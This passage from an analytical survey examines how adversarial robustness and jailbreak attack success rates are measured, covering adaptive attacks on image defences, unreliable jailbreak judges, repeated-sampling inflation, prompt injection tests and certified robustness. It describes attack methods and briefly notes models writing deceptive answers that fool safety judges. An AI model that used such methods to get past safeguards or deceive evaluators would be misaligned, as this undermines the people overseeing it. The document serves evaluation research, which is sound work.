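Researchers responded to these failures by asking for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation without one "fundamentally flawed", because existing attacks have been tuned only against existing defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

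"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports attacks that circumvented all 13 of the then-recent defences it examined, which came from three leading conferences. According to the paper, almost all of the original papers had used adaptive attacks, although its descriptions of three defences mention no explicit test of this kind. A common shortcut was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Calling the reused attack adaptive is a clear case of naming drift, because it had been adapted only to the earlier defence.

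ME-Net, for example, discards random pixels and then reconstructs the image. The ME-Net paper used the smooth-approximation attack of Athalye and colleagues but did not average the gradient over the random choices of pixels. It also introduced two adaptive attacks, which were less effective. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%. The same type of network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

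A defence called mixup inference blends each image with several others and averages the model's answers. Its paper described the adaptive attack in two ways. In the main text, the attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, and in the appendix it averaged gradients as it ran. Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to learn that the evaluation used the first method, which is much weaker because averaging several failed attempts seldom produces a success. This attack left accuracy at about 57%, compared with 63.4% for an attack that ignored the defence. An attack through the whole blending process reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

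One paper used the name "PGD" for an attack that differed from the formula above. The paper proposed a detector for adversarial examples and tested it with an attack that had to satisfy four goals at once. Its PGD code left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which can be as low as 0.00001 when a model is confident. A simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without ever triggering the detector.

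Sometimes the original attack mostly needed to run for longer. One defence trains several models to disagree, and its paper reported 48.4% accuracy with perturbations limited to 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit. In the table, each row adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy of the defended model |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original paper, with 10 steps | 48% |
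| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

An evaluator could truthfully label any of the first five rows "accuracy under PGD".

A carefully designed attack can still be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected a defence that uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class to withstand their attacks. The defence's original evaluation used a sensible adaptive attack, but that attack was partly directed at detectors it didn't need to fool. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time lowered the accuracy of one version of the defence from 55% to 37%.

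Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often such evaluations fail. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, and the researchers who proposed 12 of them confirmed the results. All 13 papers had passed peer review, so the reviewers presumably found the evaluations convincing.

### Combining several attacks

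Many papers run several attacks, and the way they combine the results can also hide weaknesses. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly before any attack. Two attacks each fool it on 30 of these images, with 10 images in common.

| Method | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Either attack alone | 100 − 30 | 70% |
| Average of the two | (70 + 70) / 2 | 70% |
| Worst case for each image | 100 − (30 + 30 − 10) | 50% |

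A real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image, so 50% is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy that these results support. The two published figures of 70% aren't enough to calculate this bound. It would be 70% if both attacks had fooled the classifier on the same 30 images, and 40% if they had fooled it on entirely different ones.

An evaluator who averages accuracy over attacks can also raise the reported robustness by adding weak ones. If an image counts as correctly classified only when every attack on it fails, an extra attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. Athalye and colleagues recommended this worst-case measure in 2018. The DEEPSEC benchmark nevertheless reported averages over attacks, which Croce and colleagues list among its shortcomings.

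A defence called *k*-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network to disrupt the gradient. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a model with this defence and measured accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%. The average is 43.0%, but the model classified only 18.5% of the images correctly under all four attacks.

### AutoAttack and its leaderboard

Croce and Hein ran those four attacks as a package called AutoAttack, which leaves an evaluator almost nothing to choose:

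- a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls
- the same method with a loss that scaling doesn't affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer
- Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 models from recent papers, not counting defences with random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For the one exception, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had run PGD from 180 starting points. AutoAttack also gave a lower figure in all nine tests on six randomized models, three of which were tested at two different perturbation limits. The drop was more than 10 points in seven of those tests.

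For the other 36 of the 49 models, the published figure was within 10 points of the new one, so many authors had tested their defences reasonably well. The large errors were most harmful when people compared defences. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% robust accuracy for their defence, and Carmon and colleagues had reported 62.5% for theirs. Under AutoAttack the figures were 36.45% and 59.53%, so anyone choosing by the published figures would have picked the much weaker model.

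RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also names its metrics well. One column, "AutoAttack robust accuracy", identifies the attack, and another, "best known robust accuracy", gives the lowest figure that anyone has obtained with any attack. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached, since this suggests gradient masking.

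Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the *k*-winners-take-all model. The paper introducing that model had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another model with the same defence to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the image. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the original 52.4% was at least 45 points too high.

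Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. In an early version from 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models at the same perturbation limit, the newest from 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best, MeanSparse, reaches 75.28%. These figures are more reliable than those in the 2018 papers because every model was tested with the same strong attacks, but they are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

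Bunzel complains that papers on robust models rarely say how well an ordinary classifier would do on unaltered images. MeanSparse classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and the average gap for the 98 models is 12 points. As with unlearning scores, readers need a reference model to judge the result.

### One attack in several versions

An attack can also become weaker when programmers rewrite it for a new software library. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six public libraries and from the original authors. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. The score measures how close an implementation came to the smallest changes that any of the attacks needed to make the model misclassify the images. An implementation that matched the best known result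 on every image would score 100%.

The table shows the scores for APGD, the adjustable-step version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. ART and AdvLib are software libraries, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Images | Limit applies to | Original code | Library version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each color value | 97.5% | 77.5% (ART) |
| CIFAR-10 | The sum of all changes | 90.9% | About 26% (ART) |
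| ImageNet | Each color value | 39.1% | 97% (AdvLib) |

The ART version starts from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before searching thoroughly. With more computing time, the gap might be smaller. On ImageNet, the original code did much worse than the library version, apparently because their default losses differ. Using an attack's original code therefore does not guarantee a strong test. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

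A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), sensibly advises evaluators to check an attack's code before relying on it. But it reports the fall from 90.9% to 26% without mentioning that this result applies only when the limit is on the sum of all changes to an image. A reader could easily assume that the result applies to the more common limit on the change to each color value, where the gap was 20 points.

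No attack scored 100% on average across the models, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

### Defences outside the standard test

AutoAttack largely fixed the problems of too few steps, badly chosen settings and misleading averages. RobustBench keeps its results reliable partly by excluding defences that AutoAttack can't test well: models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimization procedure each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues say that such defences usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, but that they would accept these defences if a reliable standard test became available. Until then, readers can't infer much about a defence's strength from its absence from the leaderboard.

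Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors, which may reject suspicious images. An attack on such a defence must both cause an error and avoid rejection. AutoAttack also tests only small changes to an image's pixels, so a model that passes may still fail if someone rotates the image or changes its colors. Language-model defences need a different kind of adaptive test.

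Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust, and that adaptive attacks can never be automated. Croce and Hein tested four of the same defences with AutoAttack, which only partly defeated two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges part of this claim. Its software searches for a suitable attack by combining components of earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Software can evidently do some of the adapting, but because it builds on methods that people devised against earlier defences, it will probably be least reliable when a defence works in a new way.

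## Attack success rates for language models

An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, so researchers can at least agree on when an attack has worked. With a language model, somebody has to read the response and decide. Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a request that it would normally refuse. Papers usually report the attack success rate, or ASR:

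ASR = requests on which the attack succeeded / requests tried

The formula leaves four things open:

- which requests the evaluator uses
- what the attacker may do to get an answer
- who or what judges whether the attack succeeded
- how the evaluator combines several attempts at the same request

A researcher can change any of these and still report an "attack success rate".

### Requests and attacks

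The choice of requests can decide whether a model looks safe. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) first tested models without any added defence. The attack success rate was 0.7% on AdvBench and 2.2% on JailbreakBench, two standard sets of requests. On a third set, HarmBench, it was 34.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. The researchers dropped AdvBench and JailbreakBench because a defence would have had almost nothing to improve.

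Some requests labeled harmful in these tests are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Without any attack, the models in the earlier study complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. The earlier study also reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80% of the time on political requests, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten political requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

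An attack can be run in different ways under the same name. Many attacks have adjustable settings, and a published success rate may describe only one configuration, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. When they rebuilt published attacks for their benchmark, they could not always reproduce the original rates. One reason was that the original papers defined success differently. Some required only that the model didn't refuse, while others required an answer that achieved the harmful aim. The newer models they tested may also have been harder to attack, and attacks tuned to one model often work less well on others.

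### Judges that look for refusals

The simplest judge checks a response for phrases that models use when they refuse, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from them. The judge recorded a successful jailbreak because the warning didn't begin with a listed phrase. In the same study, this kind of judge also counted every incoherent response as a success.

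A data set in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) suggests how large the overcount can be. None of its 330 responses is an explicit refusal, but human annotators considered only 73 to be successful jailbreaks. A judge that only looks for refusals would presumably count nearly all 330, which would give a success rate close to 100% instead of 22%. The overcount would be smaller on an ordinary test set, which includes many plain refusals that a phrase list can recognize.

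Researchers still use phrase lists. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its primary measure for about 215,000 responses, because the method is free, instantaneous and always gives the same result for the same response. It also reports results from a language-model judge, so readers can check whether the choice of measure affects the findings.

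A judge that uses more compute isn't always more accurate. Davis and colleagues compared phrase matching with three small language models that only classified whether a response complied with the request. They measured the average distance from human scores, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the worst possible score. On a set where 21% of the attacks had succeeded, the phrase list scored 0.56 and the language models all scored below 0.20. On a set where 45% had succeeded, the phrase list scored 0.30 and the language models averaged 0.39. A judge that counts too many attacks as successful has a smaller error when many of them did succeed.

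### Judges that grade the answer

Many newer judges check whether an answer is both harmful and usable. The one from the StrongREJECT benchmark, for example, first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. But these judges also differ in what they count as harmful and usable.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) collected responses from 13 open models and gave the same responses to the judges from five benchmarks. The table shows the rates of unsafe answers for one set of requests. These are not attack success rates, but papers on jailbreaks use the same kinds of judges.

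| Judge | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer with specific and convincing content | 45% |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking the policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, but their results can differ. Changing the judge generally affected the results more than changing the set of requests. The difference was modest and appeared in only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. Models that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe kept similar ranks under most combinations of requests and judges. Ranks changed much more in the middle, where one model fine-tuned for finance moved nine places.

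An ASR can also be close to the true rate only because the judge's errors partly cancel out. Mu tested the JailbreakBench judge on the set with 73 real successes and found that it was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. These figures imply that the judge found about 55 of the 73 real successes, missed about 18, and counted about 30 failed attacks as successes. It would therefore report an ASR of 85 out of 330, or 26%, compared with a true rate of 22%.

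The best judge in that comparison, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks in this set as successful, and 5.8% in another. The second set might favor JADES because the same paper introduced them, but JADES came first on both sets.

The choice of judge model matters, as do its instructions. Davis and colleagues asked three language models the same simple question about whether a response complied, and the success rate for one attack was 6%, 10% or 88%, depending on the model. Each judge had also guided its own run of the attack, so the three graded different sets of responses, and some of the difference in success rates may come from the attacks rather than the judging.

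Davis and colleagues propose a judge that infers from the response alone what request it would answer, then checks whether that request matches the original. This reduced the spread for the same attack from 82 percentage points to 12. The judge rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real jailbreaks, so Davis and colleagues warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe.

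A judge's errors do the most harm to a comparison when they differ between systems. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, on the first system, the judge counts as successful 90% of the attacks that succeed (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 30% of those that fail (its false-positive rate, or FPR), while on the second its TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16%.

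Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites cases where models write deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool the judge. A judge that agreed well with people on older models may therefore need rechecking on new ones.

### Several attempts at the same request

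Suppose an attack on a request has a 5% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

where *p* is the chance per attempt. With 50 attempts this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. One evaluator could truthfully report an attack success rate of 5% and another could report 92% for the same attack on the same model.

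Readers can't convert one figure into the other unless they know how the chance of success varies between requests. In all three cases below, the average success rate on a single attempt is 5%.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Requests with at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 92% |
| 10% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% |

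Real models fall between the extremes. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues on Qwen without a defence, a single prompt per request succeeded 34.0% of the time. If every request had that chance on each attempt, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed on 98% of requests. The actual figure was 74.3%, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. Its researchers had generated 392 responses to each request for the new attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but had generated only one response per request for the established attack. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries, so the new attack could have had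 a higher success rate without being any better per response.

They also tested repetition alone by sending plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent strength of these methods may come from repetition.

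More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. With 50 attempts per request, a model that never complied would appear to fail on about 64% of requests, because the judge would flag at least one of the 50 responses. In practice a judge tends to repeat its errors on similar responses, so the inflation would probably be smaller.

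### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues make a general argument from these problems in a paper published in January 2026. A researcher who compares two attack success rates usually wants to draw a conclusion that extends beyond the tested responses, such as that one system is safer. Each rate is then an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which population the requests come from, what the attacker may do and how the evaluator combines attempts.

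The argument gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful:

- Conceptual coherence: it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities.
- Measurement validity: each rate accurately measures the probability it is supposed to estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues use medicine to explain the first condition. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one wouldn't show that the new treatment is better. The comparison between 89% and 31% has the same fault, since one figure is for the best of 392 responses and the other is for a single response. The political requests fail the second condition, because compliance with a permitted request doesn't measure a breach of policy. In both cases, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

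These conditions are sufficient for a valid comparison, but not always necessary. An attack's success rate over 50 attempts can't be lower than its average rate on one of those attempts. So if attack A succeeds more often with one response than attack B does with 50, on the same requests and with a reliable judge, A is clearly stronger per response, even though the rates measure different things. In the published comparison with 392 responses, the attack with the higher rate was the one given more responses, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

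Readers often can't check the conditions from a paper. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Unless the original researchers kept detailed records of each attempt, nobody can recalculate the rate under another rule. The argument doesn't apply to tests that only look for examples of failure, because a single real jailbreak proves that a weakness exists.

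### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a defence by running a fixed list of attack prompts with and without it, then present the drop in success rate as evidence of robustness. The prompts usually predate the defence, like the ready-made attacks that early image-classifier defences appeared to withstand. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported retesting 12 language-model defences and getting past them with stronger adaptive attacks.

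Bayoumi and colleagues ran a fixed test and an adaptive test on the same 300 requests, with the same judge. In the fixed test, the model received one prompt per request. In the adaptive test, a second language model wrote the prompts and could revise them after each failure, up to ten attempts in all. The self-reminder defence is an instruction to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting is an instruction to treat the user's text as data. The layered defence combines the two and also makes the model check its own answer.

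| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the attack success rates in the fixed test were too close to distinguish the self-reminder (8.0%) from spotlighting (7.0%). Under the adaptive attacker, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder. A company choosing between them from the fixed results might well have picked spotlighting, the weaker defense.

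Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts rather than from the attacker learning from the model's replies. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the test on 100 requests with an attacker that knew only that each attempt had failed.

| Requests on which the attack succeeded, out of 100 | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
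| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Seeing the replies added two successes in one case and seven in the other, and neither increase was statistically significant. The label "adaptive" can therefore mislead too, if readers take it to mean that the attacker found a weakness by studying the defence. Bayoumi and colleagues didn't run this check on Llama, so it isn't clear whether the self-reminder did better there because it resists repeated attempts or because its replies revealed less to the attacker.

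A second study also found a large gap, but its comparison is less even. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent retrieves, such as a web page. The study took the highest success rate of any attack against each defence, then averaged these rates across the defences. On one Qwen model the average was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

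The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which the researchers describe as a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 cases were already easier to attack, part of the 20-point gap comes from the choice of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show how much. The gap on a Llama model was 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks probably find more weaknesses, as they did in the more closely matched tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, but the 20-point gap may overstate how much adaptation helps.

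A low success rate can also hide a problem for ordinary users, because a model that refuses every request, including safe ones, would score 0%. Bayoumi and colleagues report that, with the layered defence, Llama refused 25.6% of a set of safe requests that only sounded dangerous, up from 8.0% without it.

### How "red teaming" came to include prompt lists

In the older sense of red teaming, people imitate an adversary. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe it as copying attackers' mindset and techniques to find weaknesses in an organization's technology, procedures and staff. They then trace the field's shift toward automated tests that generate large numbers of prompts. They list HarmBench and other benchmark data sets among the resources for red-teaming exercises. They also summarize *Lessons from Red Teaming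 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which concluded that red teaming differs fundamentally from benchmarking and still needs human oversight.

Papers from 2026 use "red teaming" for different activities. Chouldechova and colleagues say they use it for adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related methods in general. A paper by He and colleagues uses it for a simulated attacker that produces training data for their defence. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026), IBM's security team "red-teamed" two models with ARES, a testing program from 2025. The program applied eight attack strategies to expand 808 starting prompts into about 15,000. In one strategy, a language model held a conversation of up to 20 turns while another judged whether the attack had succeeded.

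Automating a test does not necessarily weaken it. IBM's smaller model followed hidden instructions in 0.1% of cases on one published benchmark and 5.6% on another. In the ARES test, attacks that hid instructions in the input succeeded 15.4% of the time, and attacks that used long conversations succeeded 72%. A person testing by hand for a few hours might have found far fewer failures.

The term "red teaming" drifts from its original meaning when the test becomes a fixed list of prompts that nobody adapts to the system. A reader who sees only that a company "red-teamed" its model can't tell whether experts spent weeks looking for new weaknesses or a program sent the model prompts that target old ones. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of weaknesses, including ones that nobody had thought to look for. A fixed prompt list instead produces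 a percentage, and it can find only the failures that its prompts trigger.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. It attempts to fix the parts of the test that other evaluations leave open, starting with the definition of success. A judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2:

- Legitimization: whether the response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable. A score of 2 means that it endorses or excuses the behavior, or simply carries out the request as a routine task.
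- Enablement: whether the response helps someone to do harm. A score of 2 means that it contains specific, usable help.

A response counts as unsafe if either score is 2, except for privacy and sexual content, where only the second score applies. A response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe. So does one that praises the crime without giving useful details, though a judge looking only for usable help would count it as a failed attack.

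The benchmark has 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. Each tested model receives the plain requests and versions altered by published attacks. The main result, called the resilience gap, is the difference between the unsafe rates with and without the attacks. For eight open models, the average unsafe rate was 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

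Measuring the plain requests first prevents the common error of crediting an attack with answers that the model would have given anyway. But three of the models gave unsafe answers less often under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or that the judge may have misread their answers. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

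The threat model is deliberately narrow. The attacker sends a single text prompt, can't see inside the system and never revises the prompt after a reply. Maple and colleagues state these limits clearly, but someone who sees only the score could easily take "resilience" to mean more. The 18.65% is also an average over all the attacked responses. The most effective category of attack had an average unsafe rate of 35.7%, and an attacker who could try several attacks on the same request would probably succeed even more often.

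The judge remains the weakest part. Maple and colleagues tested it on 859 human-labeled responses, most of them labeled by a single annotator. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't have applied to the benchmark as a whole. A judge with those rates would report an ASR of at least 37.9% for any model, even one that never gave an unsafe response, yet the reported figure under attack was 18.65%. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than most of those in the main test. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and readers can't use the published ones to correct the results.

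MLCommons also grades each model relative to a reference model, which should cancel some of the judge's error. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary between models and attacks, in which case they would not fully cancel. The first version gives evaluators a written definition they can share, but it doesn't yet accurately measure what that definition describes.

### The case for fixed tests

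Fixed tests need much less computation. A fixed test of 300 requests needs 300 responses, while an attacker with ten attempts per request may need 3,000, plus a model to write the prompts. The eight adaptive runs by Bayoumi and colleagues took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. They consider this practical for anyone deploying such a model, but a developer who tests every small change couldn't wait that long each time. The adaptive attacks by He and colleagues covered only 40 cases because running them on all 420 would have cost too much.

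A fixed test is also easier to repeat. When Bayoumi and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on 100 requests a second time, the totals stayed at 72 successes without a defence and 48 with the layered one, but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome. A developer would therefore find it hard to tell from one such run whether an update had fixed a particular weakness. Fixed prompts keep the attack the same, although the model's responses and the judge's verdicts may still vary.

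This makes fixed prompts well suited to regression checks, which look for things that have stopped working. If a model gives unsafe answers to 12 of 300 prompts before an update and 27 afterward, with the same settings and judge, the developer has good reason to investigate before releasing the update. A drop from 27 to 12 would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the model could withstand an attacker who wrote new prompts.

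Fixed tests can also help researchers decide which defences to test further. A defence that fails against old prompts is already known to be weak, so it hardly needs an adaptive test, which takes more effort. Bayoumi and colleagues first ran ten configurations on the fixed prompts, then ran the adaptive test on the undefended model and the three strongest defences.

The main threat to a fixed test is that developers may train on its prompts, deliberately or by accident. The score would then improve even if the model remained just as vulnerable to slightly different attacks. MLCommons therefore keeps its attack prompts secret from everyone except authorized reviewers, so most outside researchers have to trust that the prompts match their description.

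## Certified robustness and what the certificate covers

Robust accuracy and attack success rates reflect only the attacks an evaluator tried, so a better attack can always make the results look worse. Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change a classifier's answer. The proof is usually as rigorous as the name suggests, but readers can easily assume that it covers more than it does.

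### How randomized smoothing works

Exact proofs are feasible only for fairly small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this limit by building a new classifier around an existing network. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs each copy through the network and returns the most common answer. To certify an answer, the software takes three steps:

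1. Classify 100 noisy copies to find the likely winner, such as "cat".
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count the cats. Use the count to calculate a lower bound, *p*, on the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "cat". The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
3. If *p* is above one half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

The radius is

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

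where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the network labels about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound is then about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This radius limits the Euclidean length of an alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker spreads an alteration of length 0.64 evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.64/√3,072 = 0.0115, or about 3 levels out of 255. An attacker who changes only one value can move it by 163 levels.

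The formula comes from considering the worst network that fits the count. An alteration of length *d* shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. Of all the networks that label a share *p* of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most cats has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even that network still labels this share of the shifted cloud "cat":

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

In the example, the share is 74% at a distance of 0.32 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where the majority could change. The proof needs no assumptions about the real network, so it applies to networks of any size.

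### What is guaranteed

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and can certify at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

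Testing a model against attacks gives an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a new attack can't reduce the 49%, apart from the small chance that some certificates are wrong. The 49% was measured on 500 images, and the figure for all of ImageNet could be about four points higher or lower.

Each certificate applies to a single input, and certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used. The 0.1% risk of error also applies to each image, so a service that certified a million images could issue up to about 1,000 false certificates.

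What a certificate covers also depends on how distance is measured. If every color value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by the usual limit of 8 levels, the change has a length of 1.74, nearly three times the radius in the example. A certificate for 0.64 therefore doesn't show that the classifier would pass the usual test. It is also little evidence of robustness to rotation, since turning an image slightly can change many pixels by a large amount.

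The proof also doesn't quite match the working system, because it concerns the answer that would win a vote among infinitely many noisy copies, and the system can only sample some of them. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote so close to a tie that the system often declines to answer.

A robustness certificate covers a model's answer to one input under one kind of change. A buyer or regulator who reads "certified robust" could reasonably assume that it covers the whole product in normal use, as a safety certificate for an electrical appliance does.

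### Does certification make a system secure?

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, mainly because a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers know the right labels of their test images and count only correct answers toward certified accuracy. But a company that receives an image from a stranger doesn't know the right label, and the image may already contain an attack.

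The cat example shows how an attacker could obtain a certificate for the wrong label. The attacker needs an altered image for which 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "dog". The system would then certify "dog" with a radius of 0.64, the same as for "cat". The two certified regions can't overlap, so the altered image must be at least 1.28 away from the original. Spread evenly across the image, that distance changes each color value by about 6 levels, which is within the usual limit of 8. The proof leaves open whether such an image exists.

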